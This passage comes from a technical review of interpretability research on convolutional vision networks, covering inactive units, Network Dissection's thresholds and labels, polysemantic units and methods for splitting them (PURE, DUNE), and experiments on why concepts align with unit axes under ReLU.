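| ResNet-101 on ImageNet | γ within 0.01 of zero | 0.4 | 0.0001 | 5% |
| ResNets on CIFAR-10 | zero more than 99% of the time | 0.1 | 0.0001 | at most 10% |
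| ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 | γ within 0.01 of zero | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 4% |

A fifth of the channels in ResNet-34's first layer are inactive, but those 13 channels are only 0.2% of the 7,616 filters in its main convolutional layers. This is consistent with a figure of at most 2% for whole networks. On ImageNet, the γ definition counts more units than the activity definition, probably in part because shortcuts keep some units with a tiny γ active.

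A fixed limit on γ also does not adjust for differences in scale between layers. In *Neural Rejuvenation*, Qiao, Lin and colleagues (2018) instead counted a unit as dead if its γ was below 1% of the largest in its layer. They thought every unit would probably stay alive by this definition unless training added a penalty on the size of γ.

In *Maxwell's Demon at Work*, Dufort-Labbé, D'Oro and colleagues (2024) counted the inactive filters in ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, meaning those whose output stayed below 0.01 on the training images. They plotted the counts without giving totals, but reported that a significant fraction of the 3,904 filters became inactive, particularly at high learning rates. Stronger regularization, smaller batches and training with Adam also increased the number. Their standard settings were a learning rate of 0.005 for Adam or 0.1 for gradient descent with momentum,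 and a weight decay of 0.0005.

They explain the effect of the learning rate with a random walk. A unit starts at a distance *w*₀ from the inactive zone, noise in training moves it back and forth, and it stays put if it ever enters the zone. With a learning rate η, the chance that it is still active after *t* steps is

$$P = \mathrm{erf}\!\left(\frac{w_0}{\sqrt{2\eta t}}\right)$$

where erf is the error function, which rises from 0 towards 1. If this chance is 68% at one learning rate, it is 38% at a rate four times as high. The model predicts that every unit eventually dies, but in practice most deaths came early and the number then levelled off. Dufort-Labbé and colleagues attribute this to the error signal fading as the network learns its training images. Some units also recovered. With Adam, more than 99% of inactive units were still inactive at the end of training, compared with about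 75% with ordinary gradient descent.

These results show that the share of unmatched units cannot be used to estimate the share of inactive units. In VGG-16's last layer, 38% of units are unmatched, while at most 2% of units in ordinary ImageNet ResNets are zero more than 99% of the time. These figures come from different architectures, and training can also greatly affect how many units are inactive. Frankle and colleagues cite earlier work that found more than half of the units inactive in some networks without shortcuts. Determining how many units are inactive requires measuring their activations.

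### When the threshold falls to zero

Dissection can go wrong on a unit that is active at fewer than 0.5% of positions. No positive threshold has 0.5% of the unit's activations above it, so the threshold falls to zero.

A completely inactive unit has a threshold of zero, and its score depends on how the software compares activations with that threshold. In the 2017 paper, the mask contains every pixel where the enlarged map is at least as high as the threshold. No value is negative after a ReLU, so the inactive unit's mask would contain every pixel of every image. Its IoU for each concept would then equal the share of pixels that the concept covers. Broden's eleven colours cover an average of 9.1% of pixels each, so the most common colour covers at least that much. The unit would therefore count as a colour detector with an IoU of at least 0.091, higher than the 0.087 of ResNet-152's second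 house unit.

Oikarinen and Weng write the rule with "greater than" instead. An inactive unit then has an empty mask and goes unmatched, as it should. A unit that is active at 0.1% of positions gets a mask covering 0.1% to 0.4% of the pixels, because enlarging the map spreads each active cell into its neighbours. With a 0.1% mask, the unit can reach an IoU of 0.04 only for concepts that cover up to 2.5% of the pixels, rather than the usual 12.5%. A unit that rarely activates but accurately detects something large would therefore go unmatched.

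A later PyTorch version of the dissection software makes no exception for a threshold of zero, but it labels a unit only if the IoU is above 0.05 and a second score is above 0.01. The second score is the mutual information between mask and concept divided by their joint entropy, which is the total uncertainty about the two together. A mask that covers everything gives no information about where a concept is, so it scores 0 and the unit gets no label.

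The 2017 counting script has no second condition, so its protection depends entirely on how the software draws the mask. The effect on ResNet-152's counts should be small either way. If res5c is typical of ImageNet ResNets, at most about 40 of its 2,048 units are active rarely enough to have a threshold of zero.

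## Units that respond to several concepts

In GoogLeNet, unit 225 responds to horses and dogs, and unit 759 responds to jets and white ellipsoids. Dissection keeps only a unit's highest-scoring label, so each unit appears to detect only one concept.

Suppose horses and dogs each cover 0.5% of the pixels, and a unit's mask also covers 0.5%, half of it on horses and half on dogs. The unit scores 0.33 for each animal, which is high by dissection's standards. If slightly more of the mask lies on horses, the unit is labeled "horse", and someone who reads only the label won't know that it also responds to dogs.

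Units that mix many concepts can also go unlabeled. If each concept covers 1% of the pixels and the unit's mask is divided evenly among them, a unit that responds to two concepts scores 0.20 for each, and one that responds to five scores 0.07. With nine or more concepts, the score falls below 0.04 and the unit goes unmatched.

### Broad concepts and unrelated mixtures

A unit that responds to two concepts may still have a single function. Zhou and colleagues described two GoogLeNet units as responding to generalizations of a concept. One responds to horses and dogs, which are both furry, four-legged animals. The other, unit 759, responds to jets and may detect any white ellipsoid, since a jet's body is roughly one.

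New images could help settle this. If unit 225 detects four-legged animals, cows and sheep should activate it too. If only horses and dogs activate it, the unit is closer to a mixture of those two concepts.

Some ResNet units are harder to explain as detectors of a single broad concept. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hesse, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) describes unit 1660 of a ResNet-50, which is strongly active on both digital clocks and cauliflowers. A large weight on this unit is ambiguous, unlike a large weight on a four-legged-animal unit, which would at least show that the network uses animal shapes.

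### Labels made of several concepts

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, replaced the single label with a formula that joins concepts with AND, OR and NOT. They kept dissection's 0.5% mask and its IoU score, and built the formulas up gradually:

1. Score every single concept and keep the ten best.
2. Extend each of the ten with every other concept, using AND, OR or AND NOT, and score the results.
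3. Keep the ten best formulas and repeat until they reach the maximum length.

They applied this to the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on Places. The vocabulary was 1,105 scenes, objects, parts and colours from Broden. Unit 483 shows how a formula improves on a label:

| Formula | IoU |
|---|---|
| river | 0.08 |
| water | 0.14 |
| water OR river | 0.15 |
| (water OR river) AND NOT blue | 0.16 |

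Including "river" adds pixels that the unit's mask covers but "water" misses. Excluding blue water removes pixels that the concept covers but the mask mostly doesn't.

The layer's average IoU rose from 0.059 with single labels to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts, an increase of 68%. Formulas with more than ten concepts added little. Part of the increase is guaranteed, because a search that allows longer formulas still includes the shorter ones. But some of the formulas are clearly better descriptions. Dissection labels unit 106 "bullring" with an IoU of 0.05, while a ten-concept formula that includes pitches, tennis courts and baseball fields, and excludes football fields, reaches 0.17. The unit seems to detect sports grounds in general.

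Mu and Andreas then inspected the formulas of 128 randomly chosen units and sorted them by hand:

| What the unit responds to | Units | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts with related meanings | 50 | sink OR bathtub OR toilet |
| Concepts that look alike but have unrelated names | 28 | cradle OR autobus OR fire escape |
| A narrower version of a concept | 10 | (water OR river) AND NOT blue |
| At least some unrelated concepts | 40 | operating room OR castle OR bathroom |

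By this count, 31% of the units are mixtures, though that figure is uncertain. The cradle unit would be a mixture if judged by its words alone, but Mu and Andreas saw that it detects vertical rails, for which Broden has no label. Some of the 40 units may also have a common feature that Mu and Andreas didn't spot. Other units may look pure only because the mask leaves out their weaker activations.

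Using formulas also reduces the number of duplicates. With single labels, each concept that appeared had an average of 2.6 units, and "pool table" alone had 15. With formulas of up to three concepts, the average fell to 1.03 units per formula, and with up to ten, no two units shared a formula. Mu and Andreas took this as a sign that the units are much more specialized than their labels suggest. They are probably partly right, since the bullring and water units do differ from what a single label describes. But there are 224 million ways to choose three concepts out of 1,105, so two nearly identical units could easily get different formulas. The method is also sensitive to small differences because this kind of search often misses the best formula, as La Rosa and Gilpin found.

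Mixed units can cause mistakes that their formulas help to predict. In the same ResNet-18, one of the units that contributes most to the class "clean room" also responds to ice. When Mu and Andreas pasted an igloo into a picture of a corridor, the network's prediction changed from "corridor" to "clean room". Three other networks trained on Places did not make this mistake, so it probably comes from the way this network combined its concepts. A label that named only one of the unit's concepts might not have helped anyone predict the mistake.

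### Different concepts at different strengths

If a unit responds strongly to one concept and more weakly to another, a formula based on its top 0.5% of activations can miss the second concept. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* divides a unit's activations into ranges and searches for a separate formula for each. A unit might have the formula "dog" for its strongest activations and "fur OR carpet" for its middle range.

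*Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024), which describes further tests of the clustered method, found no sign that the network ignores weak activations. Lower activation ranges had an effect on predictions similar to that of the narrow range of highest activations. In tests that included a ResNet trained on ImageNet, the clustered method's labels were also better overall than those of dissection or of Mu and Andreas's method.

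However, an additional label doesn't always mean that a unit has a second function. In one of the ranges, most units had the same few labels, often combinations of colours and backgrounds such as "sky OR blue". The units were active in that range on almost every image that matched the label. A description that fits nearly all units can't distinguish them, so these labels shouldn't count as evidence that each unit mixes sky with something else.

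### Does a "bus detector" detect buses?

In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) tested how likely an image is to contain a bus when a unit that dissection labelled a bus detector is active. They used units from GoogLeNet and VGG-16, and 100 images from each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Three of these classes are kinds of bus, so 300 of the 100,000 images were of buses.

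| Network | Bus units | Buses among the top 100 images, for the unit with the highest IoU | The same, for the best unit | Units with no bus in their four example pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 25 | 0 | 58 | 7 |
| GoogLeNet, Places | 17 | 27 | 41 | 10 |
| VGG-16, Places | 7 | 53 | 53 | 3 |

Every bus unit in GoogLeNet activated to some degree for at least 96% of the bus images, and its average activation was higher for buses than for other images. But the units also activated for between 38% and 97% of the other images. For eight of the 25 units in the ImageNet version, the 100 images that activated the unit most included no buses.

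A random set of 100 images would contain 0.3 buses on average, so a unit with 27 in its top 100 has about 90 times as many as expected by chance. That is strong evidence of a link with buses, but the other 73 images come from other classes. Some of these could still contain a bus, because ImageNet gives each image only one label and a street scene may be labelled "traffic light".

Gale and colleagues calculated hit and false-alarm rates at chosen thresholds only for AlexNet. They measured a unit's "informedness" for a class, which is

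$$J = \text{share of the class above the threshold} + \text{share of other images below it} - 1$$

A perfect detector scores 1 and a useless one scores 0. The best unit, in one of AlexNet's fully connected layers, scored 0.91 for Monarch butterflies, even though more than 99% of the images that activated it above its threshold showed something else.

Raising the threshold removes false alarms but also most of the hits. Of the 60 images that most activated another Monarch unit, 59 showed Monarchs, but those were only 5% of the 1,241 Monarch images. No unit ranked more than 8% of a class's images above every image from other classes. Gale and colleagues concluded that the hidden layers of these networks do not learn object detectors.

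The 99% figure exaggerates the problem because Monarchs made up only 0.17% of the images. Suppose 95% of the Monarch images and 5% of the others exceed a unit's threshold. That unit would be good at telling the two apart, yet about 97% of the images above its threshold would be false alarms. If half of the images were Monarchs, only 5% of those above the threshold would be false alarms.

This also explains why the airplane unit in VGG-16 that Bau and colleagues tested in 2020 looks like a success, while Gale and colleagues' best Monarch unit looks like a failure. The airplane unit's balanced accuracy, the average of the two shares in the formula, was 85.6%, which corresponds to an informedness of 0.71. By the same conversion, the Monarch unit's balanced accuracy was 95.5%. The Monarch unit looks worse mainly because Bau and colleagues weighted the two groups equally, while Gale and colleagues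 counted raw false alarms.

Another defence of Dissection is that its score measures how well a unit outlines a concept, not how well the unit classifies whole images. A unit can outline buses fairly well in street scenes and still respond to trains, shop windows or striped awnings in ImageNet's photographs. The Places networks were also given a kind of image they had not been trained on.

Dissection's own website has four example pictures for each unit, showing where the unit is most active. For 20 of the 49 bus units, none of the four pictures contained a bus. This can happen because a unit can score high enough on IoU to count as a bus detector even when most of its mask lies outside buses, and its highest activations may all be in that part of the mask.

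Gale and colleagues suggest that a unit could reasonably count as an object detector if, at some threshold, it had more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms. Network Dissection doesn't require its detectors to meet that standard. The label "bus" means that buses are likely to activate the unit, but the unit may also activate when no bus is present. Many of these units probably respond to a broader feature or to several things.

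### More features than units

Superposition is one hypothesis for why training would produce a unit that responds to both clocks and cauliflowers. Hesse and colleagues take it from 2022 work by Elhage and colleagues. On this view, a layer holds more features than it has units by giving the features overlapping directions, where a direction is a weighted combination of units.

Two units can hold three features in this way. Let a dog activate only unit A, a car only unit B, and snow both. The next layer can then recover each feature with a ReLU:

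| Image | A | B | Dog: ReLU(A − B) | Car: ReLU(B − A) | Snow: ReLU(A + B − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Snow | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Dog and car | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Both units in the example are mixed, since A responds to dogs and snow and B responds to cars and snow. The next layer can tell the three features apart as long as they appear one at a time. When a dog and a car appear together, they activate both units, as snow does, so the next layer detects snow and misses the dog and the car. Superposition should therefore favour features that rarely occur in the same image.

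Mixed units alone don't prove superposition. The snow and snout example at the start had two features and two units, so each feature could have had its own unit, yet both units were mixed. Hesse and colleagues give a separate explanation, which is that there may be no reason for a network's features to line up with its units, however many units it has.

The evidence from vision networks is mostly indirect. *Zoom In* describes the most suggestive case, a car detector in InceptionV1 whose output the next layer spreads over units that mainly detect dogs. In the same network, a sparse autoencoder recovered curve detectors for orientations that had no unit of their own, which also fits the hypothesis.

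Digital clocks and cauliflowers rarely appear in the same photograph. This is consistent with superposition, but it is weak evidence because the same is true of most pairs of ImageNet classes. A better test would be whether mixed units combine rarely co-occurring concepts more often than random pairing would.

If lack of room causes mixing, narrow layers should have more of it than wide ones, but the evidence conflicts. The SemanticLens study did find more mixing in the narrow ResNet18. But in *PURE*, Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) saw signs of less mixing in ResNet-34, whose last layer has 512 units, than in ResNet-101, whose last layer has 2,048. They left a proper comparison of architectures to future work. Superposition is a plausible explanation for mixed units in ResNet and Inception, but these results don't show how many of them it accounts for.

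### PURE: sorting a unit's images by their inputs

If clocks and cauliflowers activate unit 1660 through different units in the previous layer, those inputs can be used to separate the two concepts. Three recent methods rely on this idea.

PURE starts with the 100 images that activate a unit most. For each image it measures how much every unit *i* in the previous layer contributed to unit *k*:

$$R_i = A_i\,\frac{\partial A_k}{\partial A_i}$$

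Here *A_i* is the activation of the earlier unit, and the derivative is the rate at which unit *k* changes with it. Each image has a list of contributions, and PURE sorts these lists by similarity into groups, usually two. Each group acts as a "virtual" unit, and a new image belongs to the group its contributions most resemble.

Dreyer and colleagues applied this method to the layer before the output of ResNet-34, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, all trained on ImageNet. In ResNet-50, it separated hairy dogs from mazes in unit 2, and printed letters from orcas in unit 1381. To measure the improvement more generally, they cropped each image to the part that mattered for the unit and used CLIP to compare the crops, expecting them to be similar within groups but not between them.

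By this measure, PURE did better than an earlier method that sorts images by the activations of the unit's own layer. Those activations reflect everything in the photograph. For a unit that responds to vegetation on the horizon, they might separate pictures with boats from pictures with airplanes, although neither object affects the unit's response. PURE avoids this by counting only what contributes to the unit.

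The same comparison suggests that a few hundred of ResNet-50's 2,048 units, perhaps 10% to 20% of the layer, are mixed, because sorting each unit's images into two groups made the groups much more uniform. Mu and Andreas found 31% in ResNet-18. The two figures come from different networks, tasks and judges, so the gap may not mean much. Both suggest that most units do not mix unrelated things, at least among their strongest activations.

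CLIP may count a single broad concept as a mixture. Unit 271, for example, seems to respond to triangular shapes, which occur in toy windmills and in dogs' ears, but CLIP puts the windmills and the dogs in separate groups. Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest testing the method with people. Two groups are also too few for some units, such as 141 and 1177, which appear to respond to three concepts each.

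### Splitting the unit itself

PURE does not change the network, so there is no separate clock unit to visualize or switch off. Hesse and colleagues did change the network. They looked for units in the layer before the output of ResNet-50 that contribute substantially to two or more classes. Such a unit might detect a feature the classes share, such as the fur of several dog breeds, or a different feature for each class.

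To tell these cases apart, they averaged the previous layer's contributions separately for each class and took the cosine similarity of the two averages. They counted a unit as mixed if this similarity was below 0.5. Unit 1660, their main example, scored 0.47 for digital clocks and cauliflowers, so a slightly stricter cutoff would have excluded it.

They then replaced the unit with three new ones. The first keeps all the original inputs except those specific to cauliflowers, and the second keeps all except those specific to clocks. Both units include the inputs specific to neither concept, so the third unit contains only those inputs, and the network subtracts its value to avoid counting them twice. Suppose a clock image contributes 3 through clock inputs, 0 through cauliflower inputs and 1 through the rest. The original unit has a value of 4, and the new units have values of 4, 1 and 1.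 Since 4 + 1 − 1 = 4, later layers receive the same value as before.

The split worked well on new images. Averaged over all the mixed units found, the matching part reached 114% of the original activation for one class and 125% for the other. The part for the wrong class stayed at −9% and −21%, and the third unit was close to zero. The separation was incomplete, since faint cauliflower patterns remained in an image generated to show what activates the clock unit.

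This method needs class labels and handles two concepts at a time. It can't find a mixture within one class, or one whose concepts don't correspond to classes, so Hesse and colleagues expect it to work better in late layers.

### DUNE: parts that add up to the original

*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) removed the need for class labels and for the third unit. It collects the positions where a unit is most active and, at each one, multiplies each of the unit's inputs by its weight to find that input's contribution. It then groups positions with similar contributions, using a method that chooses the number of groups automatically. If there is only one group, it leaves the unit unchanged.

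Otherwise, it creates a part for each group and divides the original weights among the parts. An input that clearly matters more to some groups than to others goes to those groups only. The parts share all other inputs equally. Because the pieces of every weight add up to the original weight, the parts always add up to the original unit's value before the ReLU:

$$\sum_{c} w_j^{(c)} = w_j \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad \sum_c a^{(c)} = a$$

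For example, suppose a unit has weights of 0.6 on a dog input, 0.4 on a violin input and 0.2 on an input they share. Splitting it gives a dog part with weights of 0.6, 0 and 0.1, and a violin part with weights of 0, 0.4 and 0.1. On a photograph where the three inputs are 5, 0 and 1, the original unit's value is 3.2. The dog part has a value of 3.1 and the violin part 0.1, which add up to 3.2.

Bağcı and colleagues worked mainly with DINOv2, a vision transformer. They scored the similarity of the 100 images that most activated each unit on a scale from 0 to 100. The average rose from 36 for the original units to 65 for the parts DUNE split them into. Splitting the weights at random left the average at 36, so the improvement did not come from having more parts alone. In one version of the experiment, DUNE split 673 of the layer's 768 units. This is much larger than the share of mixed units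 in the ResNets, but a split only requires that a unit respond to different groups of inputs, which may be variants of one concept.

The results were less clear for ConvNeXtV2, a modern convolutional network. Its similarity score rose from 10 to 33. A second test measured how well a single concept predicts a unit's activation across many images, including weaker activations. That score barely changed, from 18.2 to 18.5, although it had more than tripled in DINOv2. When AI models judged which units' images were more coherent, DUNE's parts came fourth out of six, behind three kinds of sparse autoencoder.

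| | PURE | Hesse and colleagues | DUNE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creates real units | no | yes | yes |
| Needs class labels | no | yes | no |
| Number of parts | chosen in advance | two, plus a remainder | found for each unit |
| Keeps the network's output the same | yes | yes | yes |
| Convolutional networks tested | ResNet-34, ResNet-50, ResNet-101 | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXtV2 |

Splitting units can create more duplicates. DUNE splits each unit separately, so if ten mixed units each respond partly to dogs, it may create ten dog parts. Bağcı and colleagues suggest removing strongly correlated parts, but the remaining parts would no longer add up exactly to the original units.

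DUNE currently works only on linear layers and 1 × 1 convolutions. Each block in ResNet-152's last stage ends in a 1 × 1 convolution, so DUNE could split the correction the block computes. The value the shortcut copies from the previous block would stay mixed unless DUNE also split the units in that block. In GoogLeNet's layer 4e, 448 of the 832 units come from 3 × 3 and 5 × 5 filters, which DUNE can't yet split. If the units are numbered in the order of the four branches, units 225 and 759 both come from 1 × 1 filters. Splitting them with DUNE could then show whether horses and dogs, or jets and white ellipsoids, activate those units through different inputs.

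## Why concepts line up with single units, and how far

In the husky example, units A and B each mixed snow with snouts, and the network was just as accurate as one with separate units for snow and snouts. Training for accuracy alone therefore doesn't favour putting a concept on a single unit. Yet ResNet-152 has hundreds of units that match objects. One explanation is that almost any direction in a layer would match some concept, so the units aren't special. The other is that something in the network or its training makes units more likely than other directions to match concepts.

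### The claim that any direction will do

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) argued for the first explanation. Let φ(*x*) be the list of a layer's activations on image *x*. To study unit *i*, researchers usually look for the images that maximize φ(*x*)·*e_i*, where *e_i* has a 1 in position *i* and 0 everywhere else. Szegedy and colleagues replaced *e_i* with a random direction *v* and looked for the images that maximize φ(*x*)·*v*.

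They did this with a small convolutional network trained on handwritten digits and with AlexNet, using images the networks had not seen in training. The top images for a random direction seemed to have as much in common as the top images for a unit. Among the digits, for example, the top images for one unit shared a round stroke at the bottom, and those for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. They concluded that the meaning is in the whole space of activations and that individual units have no special role.

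The evidence was a few rows of pictures judged by eye. It included no count of how many units or directions had a clear theme, and it covered only the images with the highest values.

A direction can look coherent at the top and be mixed just below it. Suppose a direction has a weight of 0.5 on a dog unit and 0.4 on a car unit. Each unit outputs 10 on its best pictures and 6 on ordinary ones:

| Picture | Unit's output | Value in the mixed direction |
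|---|---|---|
| Best dogs | 10 | 5.0 |
| Best cars | 10 | 4.0 |
| Ordinary dogs | 6 | 3.0 |
| Ordinary cars | 6 | 2.4 |

The first row of pictures would show only dogs, but any threshold low enough to include ordinary dogs would also include the cars that activate the unit most strongly.

### Rotating a layer

Zhou and colleagues tested the claim by running dissection on random directions. They took the 256 units of conv5 in an AlexNet trained on Places and replaced them with 256 new channels, each a random combination of all the old ones. At every position in the map, the new values are

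$$r = Q\,f(x)$$

where *f*(*x*) is the list of 256 activations and *Q* is a random orthogonal matrix, which rotates the list without changing its length. The squared weights in each row of *Q* add up to 1, so a typical weight is about 1/√256, or 1/16. No single unit dominates a new channel.

The rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors than the original. In a layer that starts with about 60, as the fully trained AlexNet snapshot did, that would leave about 12. If concepts were equally easy to find in every direction, the rotated layer would match about as many concepts as the original.

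Zhou and colleagues also tested smaller rotations, using fractional powers *Q*^α that turn the layer gradually from its original position at α = 0 to the full rotation at α = 1. The number of unique detectors fell as α grew. They then repeated the full rotation ten times on two more AlexNets, one trained on ImageNet and one on a larger set of scene types. Both lost detectors, and the scene network lost more, though it started with more.

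The rotation destroys no information. The transpose *Q*ᵀ reverses it exactly, because *Q*ᵀ*Q* is the identity matrix. If *g* is the rest of the network, then a version that first applies *Q*ᵀ gives the same answer as before:

$$g(Q^{\top} r) = g(Q^{\top} Q f(x)) = g(f(x))$$

For example, take two units with activations of 3 and 1, and rotate them with

$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.8 \\ -0.8 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

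The new channels have values of 2.6 and −1.8. Applying *Q*ᵀ gives 0.6 × 2.6 + 0.8 × 1.8 = 3 and 0.8 × 2.6 − 0.6 × 1.8 = 1, the original values. The next layer already computes weighted sums, so it can include *Q*ᵀ in its weights without an extra layer.

Training can also find suitable weights without being given *Q*ᵀ. Zhou and colleagues froze a scene-trained AlexNet up to the pooled output of conv5, then reset and retrained the three layers above it. Accuracy was 50.3% before the reset. Retraining raised it to 51.9% with the original units and 51.7% with rotated ones. Two networks can thus be almost equally accurate even if one has many units that match concepts and the other has few.

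Their examples also help explain the 2013 result. For most concepts, the best original unit had a higher IoU than the best rotated channel. One rotated channel seemed to detect heads very consistently in its top images, yet its IoU over the whole dataset was lower than the head unit's. As Szegedy and colleagues found, a random direction's top images can have a clear theme, even though the direction outlines the concept poorly in other images.

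### Why ReLU singles out the units

Zhou and colleagues rotated conv5's output after its ReLU, so the next layer could reverse the rotation. If they had rotated it before the ReLU instead, the ReLU would have cut off negative values along the new axes.

Two units are enough to show this. The table starts with two inputs to the ReLU. It compares swapping the units with mixing them, where mixing replaces the two values with their sum and their difference:

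| Values before ReLU | ReLU alone | Swap, then ReLU | Mix, then ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| (1, −1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 2) |

The ReLU alone turns both inputs into (1, 0). Swapping the units first turns both into (0, 1), which the next layer can undo by swapping them back. Mixing the units first gives two different results, (1, 1) and (0, 2). No later step could produce both from (1, 0), because it would have to give different outputs for the same input. Mixing the units before the ReLU therefore changes what the layer computes.

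Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out the general rule. They looked for every invertible matrix *A* that has a matching matrix *B* with

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(A z) = B\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z) \quad \text{for all } z$$

The only such matrices reorder the units, multiply them by positive numbers, or do both. With no activation function, every invertible matrix qualifies, including every rotation. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) traces the result to 1992 work by Sussmann. It adds that with GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU, the matrices can only reorder the units.

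Godfrey and colleagues checked the rule on a five-layer network trained on CIFAR-10. They transformed the units just before a ReLU, froze everything up to that point and trained the later layers for another 50 epochs. Reordering and rescaling the units reduced accuracy much less than a random rotation did. By contrast, a rotation after the ReLU in AlexNet lowered accuracy by 0.2 percentage points.

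The rule shows that the unit axes are special to the network's arithmetic, but not that human concepts should lie along them. A plausible link is that a ReLU lets a network make a yes-or-no decision, but only one unit at a time. Suppose a snout and fur each add 1 to a unit whose constant is −1.5. The unit outputs 0.5 when both are present, but with only one, the sum is −0.5 and the ReLU makes it 0. To ignore weak evidence for a dog this way, the network must add up the evidence in a single unit before the ReLU.

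The argument also requires that the ReLU change the units' values. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that if two networks solve the same sufficiently hard task, and a linear formula (with a constant) relates their activations both before and after a ReLU layer, their unit axes must line up. The proof applies to units whose values fall on both sides of zero during the task and whose outputs the next layer uses. A unit that is always positive passes through the ReLU unchanged, so the network could mix it with other always-positive units.

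Units in separately trained networks correspond to some extent. Godfrey and colleagues joined the early layers of one CIFAR-10 network to the later layers of another that had started from different random weights. Between the two halves they put a layer that could only reorder and rescale units. Over 32 pairs of networks with an average accuracy of 91.3%, the combined network lost less than 10 percentage points of accuracy at all but one of the layers tested. If each network's axes had been random, reordering the units would have helped little.

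However, a connecting layer that could mix units freely lost almost nothing, so some of the information that one network holds in a single unit must be spread over several units in the other. Godfrey and colleagues note that mixed units would produce this pattern.

### Removing the ReLU

If ReLU is the reason that concepts line up with units, removing it should remove the advantage of units over random directions. Godfrey and colleagues tested this by rotating layers in three networks trained on ImageNet:

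- an ordinary ResNet-50, with a ReLU after each block's addition;
- a ResNet-50 that they trained without that final ReLU, which reached 76.1% accuracy;
- ConvNeXt, which also has no activation function after the addition.

They measured the share of units that pass dissection's cutoff for some concept:

| Network | ReLU after the addition | Effect of rotation on the share of matching units |
|---|---|---|
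| ResNet-50 | yes | falls |
| Modified ResNet-50 | no | stays about the same |
| ConvNeXt | no | rises |

The comparison between the two ResNets is the best evidence for the ReLU explanation because they have the same basic architecture. Without the final ReLU, the layers that write to and read from the sum are linear at that point. Their weights could therefore absorb a rotation applied to every block, so little favors one set of axes over another. The two networks without the ReLU also had far fewer matching units to begin with.

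It is slightly surprising that this ReLU matters so much, because the value that the shortcut copies from the previous block has already been through a ReLU and is never negative. The final ReLU therefore changes the sum only when the correction is negative and larger in magnitude than the copied value. For example, a correction of −0.5 reduces a copied value of 3 to 2.5, which the ReLU leaves alone, but it reduces a copied value of 0.2 to −0.3, which the ReLU sets to 0. The experiment suggests that the sum is negative often enough for the ReLU to keep concepts near the unit axes.

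Losing the special axes should make ConvNeXt's units do as well as random directions, but they do worse, so the result needs a further explanation. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025), which introduces a test for whether activations cluster around particular axes, notes that activations may line up with special axes or avoid them. If ConvNeXt's concepts tend to lie between the units, a rotation could bring some concepts closer to a single unit.

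Another explanation is the difference in counting. Godfrey and colleagues' main measure counts every matching unit, while Zhou and colleagues counted each concept once. If one concept, such as sky, causes very large activations in a few units, a random rotation would spread those activations over all the channels, and many channels might then match sky. The share of matching units would rise even though no new concept was matched.

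Results from inside the residual blocks fit the ReLU explanation less well. The share of matching units there tended to rise with rotation in both ResNet-50s, including the ordinary one. The outputs of a block's first two convolutions go through a ReLU, so under this explanation rotation should have lowered their share. A rise at the third convolution would be easier to reconcile with the explanation, because its output goes into the addition without a ReLU of its own. Godfrey and colleagues called the result surprising and did not explain it.

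Something other than an activation function can also favour certain axes. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) studied the residual stream of language models, a running sum to which each layer adds, much as a ResNet block adds to its input. No function acts on this sum one unit at a time, yet its units carry more relevant information than random directions do after training, an advantage that is close to zero before training. The effect is partial, and the paper cites 2026 work by Khosla and colleagues that found the units of convolutional networks to be much closer to the best possible axes.

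The dissection results for ResNets come from the original design, which applies a ReLU after each addition. The 2016 revision leaves the sum unchanged, as Godfrey and colleagues' modified network does, so its units at that point may match concepts no better than random directions do. The dissection counts for ResNet-152 therefore may not hold for the revised design.

A ReLU follows every convolution in GoogLeNet, so under the ReLU explanation, rotating layer 4e or 5b should reduce the number of detectors, as rotation did in AlexNet. Neither Zhou and colleagues nor Godfrey and colleagues tested this.

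### Dropout and batch normalization

Zhou and colleagues also trained variants of a scene-classifying AlexNet to see which training choices affect how well units match concepts. Removing dropout from the fully connected layers gave conv5 more texture detectors but fewer object detectors. Adding batch normalization to every convolutional layer had a larger effect, greatly reducing the number of unique detectors.

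Accuracy hardly changed, at about 50.0% for repeats of the standard network, 49.2% without dropout and 50.5% with batch normalization. The network with batch normalization was the most accurate of these but had far fewer unique detectors than the standard one.

Zhou and colleagues suggested that batch normalization "whitens" the activations and so makes it easy for training to rotate a layer's axes. Whitening gives all units the same variance and removes the correlations between them. Every direction in the layer then has the same variance, so a rotation leaves these statistics unchanged.

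But ordinary batch normalization does not remove correlations between units. Suppose two normalized units each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives one channel with variance 1.8 and another with variance 0.2. Batch normalization would then shrink the first and enlarge the second, so the rotated layer is not equivalent to the original.

Godfrey and colleagues' analysis leads to the same conclusion. Batch normalization adds ways to rescale a ReLU network's units without changing its output, but it adds no freedom to rotate them. The conjecture could still be right in a weaker form. Keeping the units on a common scale may make it easier for training to spread a concept over several of them, even if the final axes are not arbitrary. Zhou and colleagues offered the idea as an intuition and did not measure whether axes rotate during training.

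Batch normalization doesn't always prevent concepts from lining up with units. ResNet-152 and DenseNet both use it, yet they have more unique detectors than VGG-16 and AlexNet, whose original versions don't use it.

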